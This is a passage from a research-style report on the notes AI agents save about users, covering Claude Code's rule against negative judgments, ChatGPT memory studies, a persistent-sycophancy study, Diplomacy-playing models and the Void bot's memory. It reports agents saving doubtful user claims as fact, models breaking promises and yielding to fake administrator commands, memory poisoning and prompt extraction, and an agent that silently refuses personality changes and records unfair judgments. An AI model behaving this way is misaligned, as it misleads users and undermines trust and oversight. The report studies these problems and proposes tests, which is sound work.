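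Anyone who can write to the folder can change the notes. If a person typed "The user lied about the tests" into `MEMORY.md`, Claude Code would load the line, and nothing in the wording would show that Claude hadn't written it. OpenClaw keeps files it considers untrusted out of the prompt and records which session last wrote to a file, but it doesn't record earlier writes or which session wrote each line. There is therefore good evidence that a model wrote a harsh line only if a session log or the file's version history links the line to the model.

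## What agents are told to write about people

The memory tools described so far will store almost any sentence, so what an agent records about a person depends largely on the model and its writing instructions, the part of the prompt about what to save and what to leave out. One of Claude Code's instructions is to avoid saving memories about the user that "could be viewed as a negative judgement".

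The wording comes from an unofficial copy of Claude Code's source code, stored in April 2026, that a third party put online. The copy shows what the prompt contained, but not which users' sessions included it or how well the model followed it.

### Claude Code's four types of memory

The prompt sorts memories into four types:

| Type | What belongs in it | An example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
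| User | The user's role, goals, responsibilities and knowledge | Ten years of the programming language Go, but new to React, a toolkit for web pages |
| Feedback | Guidance on how to work, from both corrections and approvals | Wants terse responses with no summary at the end |
| Project | Ongoing work, deadlines and incidents, with the reasons for them | No non-critical merges after 5 March |
| Reference | Where to find information outside the project | The tool in which the team tracks certain bugs |

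A separate list covers what the model should not save, even if the user asks it to, such as temporary details of a task. The list also excludes "who-changed-what", because the project's git history already has it. This should keep out some notes that blame a colleague for a bug.

The rule on negative judgments comes at the end of the description of the user type, not in that list. It follows a reminder that the aim is to help the user.

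### Where the rule leaves room

A model could reasonably apply the rule to every note about the user, since the wording doesn't limit it to one type. But the notes most likely to become negative belong under feedback, where the prompt doesn't repeat the rule. The model is supposed to save feedback when a user says something like "no not that" or "stop doing X". Each entry begins with an instruction for future work, followed by a line for the reason the user gave and another for when the instruction applies.

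In one of the prompt's examples, a user tells the model to stop summarising its work at the end of every response, because they can read the list of changes themselves. The sample memory is "this user wants terse responses with no trailing summaries", which a later session can follow directly. A model could also have written "the user is impatient", but a later session would have to guess how to act on that, and one remark about summaries is poor evidence of someone's temperament. Even the sample memory goes a little beyond the message, since a person who dislikes closing summaries may still want long explanations.

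The model could also record a judgment on the line for reasons. It is told to give the user's own reason, such as "the user can read the changes." It could instead write "the user gets annoyed easily," which fits the format but isn't the reason the user gave. If the user gave no reason, the model has to leave the line empty or supply a motive.

The prompt includes an instruction to save approvals as well as corrections, because a model that saves only corrections may become overly cautious. Saving only corrections would also make the user look harder to please than they are.

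Other people get less protection, because the rule mentions only the user. A version of the prompt for teams keeps user memories private but encourages saving project memories, which are supposed to cover who is doing what and why, in a shared folder. "The design team keeps missing its dates" would count as a project memory, and everyone working on the project could then receive it. This version forbids saving sensitive data such as passwords in the shared folder, but has no equivalent rule about criticism of colleagues.

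The phrase "could be viewed as" is also broad. Someone might view "new to React" as a negative judgment, though it is an example of a good memory in the prompt. In the skipped-tests case, the rule plainly excludes "The user lied about the tests". The rule is less clear about the event note, which puts the user's statement beside a log that contradicts it. One model might leave the note out as unflattering, while another might save it under "project" as an incident.

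### Whether the rule survives in later versions

Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a list that a software company extracts from each release, still included a description of user memories, listed at 122 tokens, in version 2.1.186, from 22 June. That length would fit a nearly unchanged version of the April passage, which has 117 words, but the list gives only a one-line summary and doesn't show whether the rule is still there.

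The list also includes separate instructions for helper agents that extract memories from recent conversation or consolidate old ones. A rule in the main model's prompt doesn't automatically apply to those helpers.

According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.212* (2026), an unofficial account of the 16 July release, the prompt now gives stronger guidance to save corrections, "including skeptical pushback", and to do so before the turn ends. Saving promptly means that fewer corrections get lost, but the model may write about a disagreement before the user has had a chance to explain.

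Eight days later, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had deleted many fixed rules and left those decisions to the model's judgment. Automatic memory remained, but the article doesn't mention the rule on negative judgments. Anthropic reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but these would be unlikely to detect harsher notes about users. The rule was in the April copy and probably lasted until June in some form, but it may or may not be in the prompt that current models receive.

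### What other tools ask for

Unofficial copies of two other prompts show how instructions could affect the judgments an agent records without mentioning judgments at all. *Memory Writing Agent*, a prompt for Codex's background process, lists helping future agents "deeply understand the user" as one of its aims. That is much broader than recording a preference for short answers, and a model could take it as a reason to write about the user's motives.

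The second copy, *Memory Prompt.txt*, dates from December 2025 or earlier and comes from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Under this prompt, a model rates each possible memory from 1 to 5. General preferences that a later session can act on get a 4 or 5, and entries that apply only to the code under discussion get a 1 or 2. The event note about the skipped tests concerns a single change, so it would probably score low. "Don't rely on this user's reports about tests" is general and easy to act on, so it might score higher. Filtering by these scores could therefore keep the sweeping claim and discard the evidence for it.

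Nous Research gives Hermes Agent's user file a narrower purpose, covering preferences, communication style and expectations. To limit the damage from bad notes, LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT* also warns the model that stored text may be wrong or that someone other than the current user may have written it.

### Twelve open-source agents

The widest comparison of such instructions is *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), which examines twelve open-source projects. These include AI companions, which people use as friends or partners, and assistants built from similar parts. For each project, the paper traces what the agent remembers, how it describes itself, when it contacts the user, what it does in the background and what it can do outside the chat.

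Feng and colleagues read the code and prompts without running any of the systems, so their findings concern what each design calls for or allows. They chose the twelve systems from 93 eligible projects because they differed from one another, so the sample can't show how common any design is.

| Project | Intended use | What it keeps about the user or the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Psycheros | Companion | Moments chosen for their emotional tone and importance to the relationship |
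| Miru | Companion | The model's impressions of the user and an account of the relationship |
| N.E.K.O | Companion | Facts about the user, the character and the relationship, with the user's corrections |
| pulse | Companion | Separate journals about the agent, the user and the relationship |
| GAIA | Assistant | Lasting facts, temporary states, tasks and life events |
| Leon | Assistant | Facts, preferences and commitments |
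| Sentient | Assistant | Facts from many parts of life, including health and relationships |
| OpenClaw | Assistant | A user profile, lasting memory and daily notes |
| Letta Code | Both | Corrections, preferences and ways of working |
| dylan-heartbeat | Companion add-on | A timeline of the conversation and a diary |
| Ombre-Brain | Companion add-on | Memories with scores for importance and emotion |
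| mcp-memory-service | Add-on for any agent | Whatever the main agent stores |

GAIA and Miru differ most on whose statements count as evidence. GAIA's prompt tells the model to count the user's own statements as evidence about the user, but not the assistant's claims, so that a guess isn't later mistaken for a fact. Under this rule, the model should not record "The user lied about the tests", because the user never said so. The rule doesn't protect third parties, though. If a user calls a colleague lazy, GAIA's prompt gives the model no obvious reason to leave that out, because the user said it.

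Miru, a companion agent, stores the model's impressions of the user. Its prompt tells the model to note the user's emotional triggers and habits, and suggests that silence may be a sign of restraint and a long absence a sign of coldness. Its notes could therefore describe someone who spent a week in hospital as distant. Miru also records how the user responds to its unprompted messages as part of the history of their relationship, so declining to chat one evening can affect how close the agent thinks they are. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the user this record.

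Of these projects, only Miru records a refusal as something about the person. The others adjust their later offers. N.E.K.O waits longer before its next invitation if the user declines a game. Leon has a model decide whether the reply was a refusal and, if so, makes similar suggestions less often, so a misread "maybe later" could have a lasting effect. GAIA's prompt instructs the model not to repeat an offer the user has declined.

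Instructions for assistants can also call for personal inferences. Letta Code's default template for notes about the user covers the person's motivations and frustrations. A user might state both, but a model filling in the template could also guess, and an entry such as "frustrated by having to explain things twice" comes close to a judgment. Companions also differ from one another. N.E.K.O's prompt calls for a history of the user's corrections, and in one of its modes the software skips stretches of conversation in which the user didn't take part.

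### Revision, deletion and what users can see

Several of these agents also change their notes while the user is away. Sentient waits until the user is idle, then merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and may update its general picture of the user. OpenClaw has an optional background job that moves recent memories into a lasting file without notifying anyone. The pulse agent prompts its model to revise journal entries unchanged for 30 days, and does so more forcefully after 90. This could correct an unfair entry, but it could also lead the model to change an accurate one merely because it is old.

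Outdated or deleted memories often stay in storage. When a fact changes, pulse and GAIA mark the old version as superseded and keep it. Leon marks a memory as deleted, then removes it permanently after a set period. Ombre-Brain lets memories fade and moves the faded ones to an archive. Its formula gives more weight to memories that are important, often recalled or emotionally intense, so a quarrel might stay available longer than a quiet afternoon's work, even if the user would prefer the opposite.

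Users can see little of this in conversation. A reply that shows familiarity with the user looks the same whether it rests on something the user said, something the model inferred or one of the model's own earlier replies. After Sentient revises its notes, the user may notice only that its answers have changed. Feng and colleagues argue that users should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves, including inferences, revisions and what a request to forget actually removes. They make an exception for an agent's writing about itself, because some users prefer not to read it.

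Their evidence for that preference comes from interviews with ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described the agent as a romantic partner, and six had no programming experience before they started. One participant said she rarely interfered with the diaries and letters her agent wrote, but she stepped in when the agent revealed her occupation in a public forum post. Another set up an email account that let her agent write to pen pals without her reading the letters.

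Participants generally understood how their agents worked and still felt that the agents made choices. One had programmed her agent to wake up on a schedule, and was moved when it looked up a school she had once mentioned regretting. She knew the waking was automatic, but she regarded the search as the agent's decision. Someone who feels this way may leave an agent's diary unread out of respect, and the diary could easily include opinions about her. The interviews can't show whether any diaries did, because Feng and colleagues didn't access the agents' records. The participants also all came from one social media platform.

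### The case for and against a ban

The best reason to forbid negative judgments is that the model will often be wrong. A conversation rarely shows what someone believed or intended, as the skipped tests illustrate, and a note can preserve a wrong guess for months. Such a note is also unfair to the person it describes, who may have no chance to answer it. An agent that reads "the user is careless" at the start of a later session may answer coldly, and a user who finds that sentence in the file may reasonably stop trusting the agent. With a flat ban, the model also doesn't have to decide, in the middle of an argument, whether its evidence is good enough.

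The main drawback is that the agent can lose a useful warning when it leaves out the insult, as it would if it saved nothing about the skipped tests. The loss would be more serious with a user who had repeatedly asked the agent to hide failures from a manager.

An agent may also record the same judgment in politer language. "The user likes to move fast, so confirm test results independently" sounds like a working preference, but it implies much the same suspicion and omits the date or log that someone would need to dispute it. A search for accusations would probably miss it. A ban on negative judgments also still allows flattering ones, so a file could describe someone as scrupulous but never as careless, whatever the evidence.

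A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The model could record what happened, with the date and source, and leave out conclusions about character, whether good or bad. It could write any precaution as an instruction about the work, such as "check the build log before merging". If the same thing happened three times, the model would have three dated events to consider in a later session. This takes more space than writing "unreliable", and true events can still mislead if the model records only the failures. The rule still seems better than a broad ban or no rule.

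Only testing could show whether Claude Code's actual rule leads to fewer judgments or just gentler ones. The developers mention no test in their comments beside the rule in the April copy, and Feng and colleagues did not run any of the systems they studied.

### Prompt rules and checks in code

A rule in a prompt is text that the model weighs together with everything else in its context. The model may usually follow the rule, but nothing stops it from writing "the user lied". Anthropic similarly describes the files Claude Code loads as "context, not enforced configuration". A user who wants to block an action regardless of what Claude decides needs a hook, which is code that Claude Code runs before the action.

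The April copy suggests that a prompt rule's effect can depend on its placement and heading. The developers' comments describe tests of an instruction to check that a remembered file or function still exists before recommending it. The model failed both trials without the instruction and passed all three when the instruction had its own section. When the developers moved it into a list under another heading, the model failed all three. In another comparison, changing only the heading raised the result from zero passes in three trials to three. These trials were few and tested a different rule, but placement may also matter for the rule on negative judgments, which is one clause at the end of a paragraph.

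Feng and colleagues found the same divide in how agents decide whether to contact someone. Sentient's code holds back notifications during quiet hours, whatever the model proposes. GAIA's prompt tells the model to end an outdated background task without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. dylan-heartbeat normally sends anything the model writes to the user's phone, unless the model outputs a specific marker for taking no action. An unwanted message from Sentient would mean that the developers' checks had missed a case, and one from GAIA would mean that the model had ignored an instruction. An unwanted message from dylan-heartbeat might mean only that the program was working as designed. GAIA's rule against treating its own claims as facts about the user is also only a prompt instruction.

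People seem to add firm limits after something goes wrong. One of the interviewed women gave her agent read-only access to her files after it had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

Code is much better at blocking an action than at recognising an unfair sentence. A simple filter for "lied" would block a note that the user had applied for a job, because "applied" contains "lied", but would allow "economical with the truth". Code could require a second model to review each entry, but that model would also be following a prompt. In the April copy, the code that reads a memory's type accepts files with a missing or unknown label and doesn't examine the text.

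Code can enforce a note's form more easily than its content. It could require a date, a session and a quoted statement or log line for any entry about a person, and reject an entry without all three or hold it until the user approves it. "The user lied about the tests" could still pass with all of those attached, but anyone who opened the file could compare the accusation with its evidence.

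## What has been measured about the notes models write

Most of the evidence about what models write comes from ChatGPT users who gave researchers copies of their chat histories. The copies include the entries that the model saved with ChatGPT's bio tool during the conversations. The researchers were mainly looking for privacy problems, and none counted how often an entry criticises the user.

### Three analyses of ChatGPT memories

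Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 entries from 65 of their 80 donors, most of them in Europe and the United States. Two other analyses cover different countries. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) looked for health information in the chats and memories of people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label a larger set of entries for several kinds of private information.

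| Study | Material | No request detected | Human check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 2,050 entries, 65 people | 96% | Two researchers labelled samples |
| Zaman and Hoque | 7,051 memory logs, 766 people | 95.36% | Two researchers reviewed 200 cases |
| Garimella | 12,112 entries, 766 people | 99.4% | Spot checks, no agreement rates |

The two larger sets are probably not independent, since both have 766 users and both analyses cite the same data collection. Zaman and Hoque grouped entries by conversation, which may be why their total is lower.

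The two studies also looked for requests in different ways. Zaman and Hoque searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this" in four languages, allowing for typing errors, and found a request behind 4.64% of the updates. Garimella found signs of one for only 0.6% of entries. The first rate is nearly eight times the second, although both seem to come from the same people's chats. On either figure, ChatGPT wrote almost all of these notes without a request, so they mostly reflect the model's own selection.

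Garimella found that about 65% of memory entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as wanting short replies with bullet points. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, done in a few hours for less than $10, and says it needs checking.

### What "psychological" means

Dash and colleagues report that 52% of the memory entries they studied contain psychological information. They used seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (how someone experiences things), knowledge, beliefs and the understanding of non-literal language. GPT-4o labelled every entry, then reviewed its labels and removed any that the text didn't support. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. On average, they agreed with each other 96% of the time and with GPT-4o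 93%.

Desires appear in 73% of the psychological entries, and so in more than a third of all entries. Desires include ordinary preferences and goals, so many of the entries classed as psychological (52% of the total) are less intimate than the label suggests. Emotions appear in only 14% of the psychological entries.

An entry such as "has a fear of failure" isn't a judgment of the user's honesty, competence or conduct, whether it is a self-report or an inference. The percentages in these three studies can't be used to calculate a rate of negative judgments, because the labels don't separate judgments from other entries. Among the examples that Dash and colleagues print, the closest to a remark about competence says that the user "did not know what a Gantt chart was" and then learned. This is a fairly kind note about an event. "The user is ignorant about project management" would be a judgment,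 but it could get the same label, "knowledge".

Garimella's labels included whether an entry made a psychological inference and whether the user had stated its content or ChatGPT had inferred it, but the article doesn't give a rate for either. It does mention an entry that records a user's belief that they may have antisocial personality disorder. If ChatGPT had left out the words attributing the belief to the user, this self-report would read as a severe judgment.

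Negative statements may be more common in entries about other people. Garimella found 703 entries, from 205 users, that identify someone other than the user, including some about former partners' behaviour. People often complain about former partners, so some of these entries are probably unflattering, but Garimella didn't measure their tone.

### How closely the entries match the conversations

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what the user said. The figure comes from matching words. They define the measure as the share of an entry's words that also appear in the text they compare it with, so it doesn't mean that 84% of entries are accurate. The result also depends on how much text they include:

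| Text compared with the entry | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The user's latest message | 47% |
| The user's messages in that conversation | 63% |
| Those messages and earlier memories from the conversation | 70% |
| The user's full history, including earlier memories | 84% |

In the last two rows, ChatGPT's own earlier notes count as grounding, so if it had saved an unfair remark once, a repetition of that remark would look better supported.

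Word matching is a poor test of fairness. In the skipped-tests case, the user wrote, "The tests passed, go ahead and merge." Half of the words in "The user lied about the tests" appear in that message, slightly above the 47% average for a latest message, but "lied", the word that makes the accusation, is not among them.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate whether each entry followed from the user's full history, which is a better test of whether entries are fair. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two researchers also rated 50 of the entries, and they agreed with each other 99% of the time and with GPT-4o 93.7%. Some entries got low ratings only because the information was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see.

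In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for bands like Nirvana. That is probably true and does no harm if it isn't. Going equally far beyond the evidence, from "the user's statement was false" to "the user lied", could do a lot of harm. About 185 entries have weak or no support, and someone with access to the data could read them all in an afternoon to see whether any are accusations.

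### What happened to sensitive facts

According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to save sensitive data, such as health or religion, unless the user asks. They still found data that European privacy law specially protects in 7% of memory entries, most often about health. That figure is rough, because the researchers agreed with GPT-4o on these legal labels only 74% of the time. It also doesn't show how many more such entries ChatGPT would have written without the instruction. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an instruction not to record negative judgments would keep all of them out.

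Zaman and Hoque report a much higher figure, finding health disclosures in 41% of memory logs, but their own results cast doubt on it. The same model gave 82% of the logs the lowest risk score, which under the scoring rules is only for text with no personal health data. If those scores are right, at most 18% of the logs contain such data.

Zaman and Hoque observe, more usefully, that a memory can record a passing problem as a lasting one. If a user asks about a cough, the entry may say that they have a persistent cough. Zaman and Hoque don't say how often this happens, and they altered identifying details in their examples to protect the users. An agent that recorded "the user is unreliable" after one false report would make the same mistake.

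Researchers may not be able to repeat this work on ChatGPT's newer memory. As of September 2026, OpenAI shows users a summary by default instead of the list of entries. Zaman and Hoque say the data export, to the best of their knowledge, no longer contains the entries.

### The "bad interaction quality" line

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to use a profile drawn from a user's past chats, in addition to saved memories. Users could not open this profile in their settings, but some found a prompt that made ChatGPT print it. Willison (2025) published the prompt and commented on his own results in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. He posted the full text under his GitHub username, simonw (2025).

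The last section of the text, "User Interaction Metadata", contains mostly technical details such as his device, subscription and account age. One line describes his last 121 messages. It lists the most common topics, followed by "30 messages are good interaction quality (25%); 9 messages are bad interaction quality (7%)".

This could be a score for the user's behaviour, but "bad interaction quality" might equally mean that ChatGPT gave a poor answer or that the user had to ask again. The line also includes no explanation of the other 82 messages.

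*How ChatGPT Remembers You*, an article on Embrace the Red by AI security tester Johann Rehberger, includes a second printout that has no such rating. There, the same section starts with "Auto-generated from ChatGPT request activity", and the saved memories from the bio tool are in a different section. The rating therefore seems to come from a separate process that OpenAI runs, not from the model's own edits to its notes.

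Both printouts are also a model's reproduction of its prompt, which can contain errors. Rehberger's printout listed three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. The two printouts share several lines of metadata in nearly the same wording, so ChatGPT probably didn't invent the whole section. The quality rating is less certain because only Willison's printout includes it.

The judgments in the rest of Willison's profile are flattering. It credits him with "strong technical expertise" and describes him as well informed about political systems. He often criticised ChatGPT's first answers, and the profile records this as a preference for refining work in steps.

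Rehberger's profile is more surprising because he had repeatedly tried to plant false information in ChatGPT's memory and get around its safeguards. The profile describes "an analytical and structured problem-solving approach" and doesn't call him manipulative. It also identified him as a security researcher, which gave his behaviour an innocent explanation. Two profiles of technical experts can't show how the same process would describe an ordinary user who lied to ChatGPT.

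### Agents that save what users claim

If agents tend to side with their users, they probably write fewer harsh notes about them. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related tendency they call persistent sycophancy, in which an agent accepts a doubtful claim from a user, saves it, and relies on it in a later session.

One study tested sixteen models on 1,600 tasks each in two agents, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a scripted user makes a claim over five messages. The software then wipes the conversation but keeps the agent's notes, and the agent is asked three neutral questions in a new session. In one task, the user insists that people should catalog everything and never throw anything away, a method the user calls "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as the user's preference. When asked in the new session for a decluttering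 guide for clients, the agent told the clients to catalog every item.

Depending on the model, Hermes Agent saved the claim in 20% to 73% of runs and OpenClaw in 10% to 54%. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. The agents chose which claims to save, so part of this gap could be because persuasive claims are more likely to be both saved and repeated. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task.

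The wording of the notes is more relevant to judgments. Mao and colleagues report a rate of 38.8% for notes that gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by presenting an opinion as a fact, and 25% for notes that dropped the source. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. With the model MiniMax-M3 in Hermes Agent, the paper reports added authority in 34.1% of cases but saving in only 22.8% of runs, so the two figures can't both count saved notes as a share of all runs. The examples do show that notes sometimes add authority. In one, OpenClaw rewrote a single opinion as part of the user's background and philosophy.

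This is some evidence against the idea that agents fill their notes with complaints. An agent that records a doubtful claim as settled does nearly the opposite of writing "the user was wrong". The tendency is weakening, though. The latest models in the study challenged the claim in 27.6% of first chats and generally saved it less often than their predecessors. A model that challenges users more also has more occasions to note that they were wrong, but Mao and colleagues didn't examine whether it does so.

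Half of the tasks use situations from an online advice forum. If the situation is a quarrel, an agent that accepts the user's account may also save an unfair view of the other person.

Mao and colleagues also tested instructions about what to write to memory, using MiniMax-M3. A weak warning, given before the claim could be saved in the first chat, made little difference. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of runs in Hermes Agent and from 23.6% to 13.9% in OpenClaw, so about three-fifths of the saves still happened. A rule against negative judgments might work better or worse, because it forbids a kind of sentence rather than one particular claim.

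### Private ratings in a game

Models write negative assessments of others when prompted to. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. Each model has a private diary and rates every other player as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. The software updates the ratings after each round of negotiation and includes them, along with the diary, in the model's prompt.

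This is close to self-edited memory about other people, but the ratings are part of the game's design, so they can't show whether a model would write "enemy" about someone without being asked to choose a rating. The word also describes a player's position in the game more than their character, and lying is an accepted tactic in Diplomacy.

The ratings seem to largely follow power. For every model except Claude Opus 4, relations with the other players generally worsened as the model gained territory, whether or not anyone had behaved badly.

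A player's recorded reputation could also improve through words alone, with no change in how it had behaved. In one experiment, all the other powers began with Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey tried to win them over. The small model playing its opponents responded better to lies and apologies than to appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Fake administrator commands succeeded in 31% of attempts.

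Duffy and colleagues also found that the average share of promises broken ranged from 35% to 51% across four models. Comparing each broken promise with the victim's next diary entry would show whether models record dishonesty, at least in a game, but the paper's main analysis links the ratings to territory. The popular coverage doesn't address this either. Every's *would your llm ever lie to you* calls some of the models "master manipulators", but that describes how they played, not what they wrote in private.

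### A proposed test

None of these studies pairs an agent with a dishonest or rude user and then checks its notes for judgments, though another study may have. They therefore can't show how often agents record judgments about such users. The notes of a single public agent such as Void can provide real examples, but they can't establish a rate either. The rest of this section proposes a test and reports no results.

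The test would use scripted users and coding tasks like the one with the skipped tests. In every version the user would write that the tests had passed, but the evidence available to the agent would differ:

| User | Evidence available to the agent |
|---|---|
| Correct | The log shows that the tests passed |
| Unexplained | The log shows that the tests never ran, and the session ends |
| Mistaken | The log shows the same, and the user explains that they opened the wrong results |
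| Deceptive | The log shows the same, and the user admits knowing this and asks the agent to hide it from a manager |

Each user would have a polite and a rude version, making eight scripts. The rude user with correct information is especially useful, because any criticism in that agent's notes would have to be a reaction to the user's tone.

Each script would run under four writing instructions. The first would only tell the agent that it has a memory. The second would ask for "key details about the person", as Letta's default description does. The third would copy Claude Code's rule against negative judgments, and the fourth would ask for dated events with their sources and no conclusions about character. With 50 runs of each combination, the test would need 1,600 runs per model. If a combination produced no judgments in 50 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, so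 claims about rarer judgments would need more runs. The scripts should also cover several tasks, or the result might depend on one log file.

After each run, the software would save every change to the notes and restore the memory to its original state. Two coders would then sort the new entries into quotations, event notes, inferences and judgments, without knowing which model or instruction had produced them. They would need to read the conversation to tell event notes from inferences, but this would also show them how the user had behaved, so a second pair should sort the same entries without seeing the conversation. The coders would also mark whether each judgment was favourable and whether the evidence supported it.

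Simple percentage agreement would be misleading here. If only 2% of entries were judgments, two coders who never marked one would agree perfectly and miss them all. The researchers should report how often the coders agreed on the entries that at least one of them marked as a judgment.

Polite suspicion, such as "confirm this user's test results independently", needs its own label. If an agent under Claude Code's rule wrote that sentence much more often after working with the deceptive user than with the correct one, the rule would have changed the agent's wording more than its judgment. The advice would be sensible for the deceptive user, but much harder to defend if the agent wrote it just as often after the honest mistake.

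## What one public agent wrote about the people it met

Void is an agent that talks to strangers on Bluesky and X. Cameron Pfiffer, who also writes online as cameron.stream, runs it and publishes its code and copies of its memory. One of these copies, in *Update void*, contains every memory block in the agent's context on the morning of 7 August 2025, when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The blocks include notes about people who had questioned the agent, joked with it or just reposted it.

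### Separate blocks and shared ones

Void at first kept short notes on everyone in one shared block and more detailed notes in a separate block for each person. The shared block filled up with notes on at least 38 people, and the agent could no longer add to it, cameron.stream reported in *User block consolidation*. The solution was to move each person's short notes into their own block. His made-up example of one of these blocks says that he "needs to do more pushups", which is a joke but also a judgment about him.

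*Void's Memory System Analysis*, from the project of another Bluesky bot, phi, describes how these blocks work. When someone mentions Void, the software attaches a block for every account in the thread. If an account has no block, the software creates one with a line saying that there is no information yet. Void can read and edit the blocks while it replies, and the software detaches them afterwards. The analysis lists privacy as an advantage, because notes about one user aren't available when Void talks to another. It also warns that an error could leave blocks attached.

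That seems to have happened by August. The export has 36 blocks for X accounts in the context, although the agent wasn't talking to any of those people at the time. If someone had started a conversation then, the model's context would have included notes on 17 unrelated accounts. The other 19 blocks were blank, including one for Void's own X account.

Other blocks are always shared. One lists known bots, another holds the agent's rules of conduct, and a third records hypotheses, many of them about particular accounts. A scratchpad holds items that don't fit elsewhere. According to its description, the agent should not use it for information about specific users, but its longest part is a list of 31 accounts under the heading "User Information (Failures)".

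The heading refers to Void's broken tools for editing user blocks. They had been failing since 5 August, so the agent wrote its notes about people in a block it could still edit. *Letta Dynamic Block Loading Issue* describes a similar fault, in which Void's memory functions couldn't find blocks that the software had attached while the agent was running. Faults like these can turn a note meant for one person's block into text that the model reads in every conversation.

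Pfiffer regularly asked the agent to move such notes back, and the results varied "a lot" (*subagent*, cameron.stream). He proposed a second agent that would sort the blocks every few hours and could carry out requests such as "forget everything about Alice". It would have to search every block, because deleting Alice's own block would leave whatever the first agent had written about her in other blocks.

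### What the notes contain

Most of the notes are harmless. Counting repeated lines once, the three largest collections of notes about accounts break down like this:

| Where | Accounts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| X user blocks | 36 | 19 blank. The rest have 35 notes: 24 events, 5 links to other accounts or handles, 1 interest and 5 judgments |
| Scratchpad list | 31 | 16 described mainly by topic, 9 by something they said or did, 6 blank |
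| Known bots | 19 | 12 with a description, 7 with only a name |

Several entries include a quoted phrase, such as the note that one person "perceives me as 'confined in my identity'", but no entry is purely a quotation. The event notes are mostly about trivial things, such as people reposting the agent's introduction, asking how it was doing, or complaining about X's API.

The topic notes fall between event notes and inferences. "Animals, nature, art" summarises what someone posts, but it also suggests what they care about. Under one account the agent wrote "Finance interest?", where the question mark shows that this is a guess. In another entry it listed "conspiracy theories" among a person's topics without noting whether the person believes, mocks or studies them. Anyone who read that as a belief would be treating a topic note as something close to a judgment.

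Some scratchpad entries add a mild opinion, such as "inquisitive and positive" or "analytical and critical". If these also count as judgments, favorable ones would be at least as common as unfavorable ones on that list.

### The unfavorable judgments

Three of the five judgments in the X user blocks concern Grok, xAI's chatbot. The other two concern accounts labeled in the notes as users, which are apparently people's. Including the shared blocks, there are seven negative judgments of six such accounts, not counting an account treated in the notes as another AI agent.

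| What the note claims | Where the claim came from | What the agent does about it |
|---|---|---|
| An account is linked to "obsessive behavior and hate speech" | No source given | The account is muted |
| An account is "low quality" | Unnamed other users | No muting recorded, but the account is on the bot list |
| Asking for administrator rights was an attempt to alter the agent (two accounts) | Apparently the agent | Nothing recorded |
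| An account contradicts itself on purpose, as a test | The agent's hypothesis | Nothing recorded |
| The same account regularly tries to change the agent's personality | The persona block, writer unknown | The agent refuses without telling the person |
| An account put "pseudospiritual AI gunk" into the agent's memory | The administrator, with support from the agent's memories | Nothing recorded |

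The first note is the most serious and among the hardest to check. It has no date, example or source. It describes a user "associated with" a banned user "who engages in" the bad behavior, which could mean that either user engaged in it. The muted user may have done nothing wrong and simply known the banned one. Void's style guide still credits a piece of writing advice to an account with the banned user's name.

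In the "low quality" note, Void is more careful at first and attributes the phrase to other users. In the next sentence it adds, without attribution, that the account posts "low-information-density content". That wording is Void's own, since its persona block describes it as built for efficient information transfer, and it applies the same standard to its own conversations. Void has therefore turned a remark by unnamed people into its own assessment. Elsewhere on the list, a complaint about a bot that cuts off conversations includes the word "reportedly" and names the person who reported it, which makes it much easier to check.

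Both notes are on a list that is supposed to contain bots. One of Void's rules is not to engage with bots or suspected bots and to ignore their notifications. If the agent applied that rule to everyone on the list, the person described as low quality would get no replies, although nobody had muted them. The export doesn't show who added either note to the list. One rule allows only the administrator to change the list, while another requires the agent to add muted accounts itself.

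The notes about administrator rights first record that the user asked for the rights and offered to "set me free". The agent then adds, "This constitutes an attempt to alter my core operational parameters." The request may have been a joke, since people have long teased chatbots about escaping. But Void's persona block includes a warning that users will regularly try to modify its personality, so the model had a reason to take the request seriously. For one of the two people, this is the only substantive note, and it follows the placeholder line saying that there is no information about them yet.

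The other person's block has the same two sentences word for word. Perhaps both people made the same offer, or perhaps the agent recorded one person's request twice while both blocks were attached. The other person's block also describes a "high-trust communication channel" with that user, built on a game with three secret words. A model reading it would find the same user described as a trusted friend and as someone who once tried to tamper with it.

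The origin of Void's judgments about Grok is much clearer. Pfiffer called Void's long conversation with Grok "vapid" and "pseudo intellectual nonsense", and Void recorded these remarks in quotation marks under his name. The opinion then became a general rule that Void should avoid "vapid" conversations, particularly with other AI agents. The rule cites the administrator but doesn't mention Grok, so someone who read only the rules wouldn't know that it probably came from one conversation.

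### Notes that avoid an accusation

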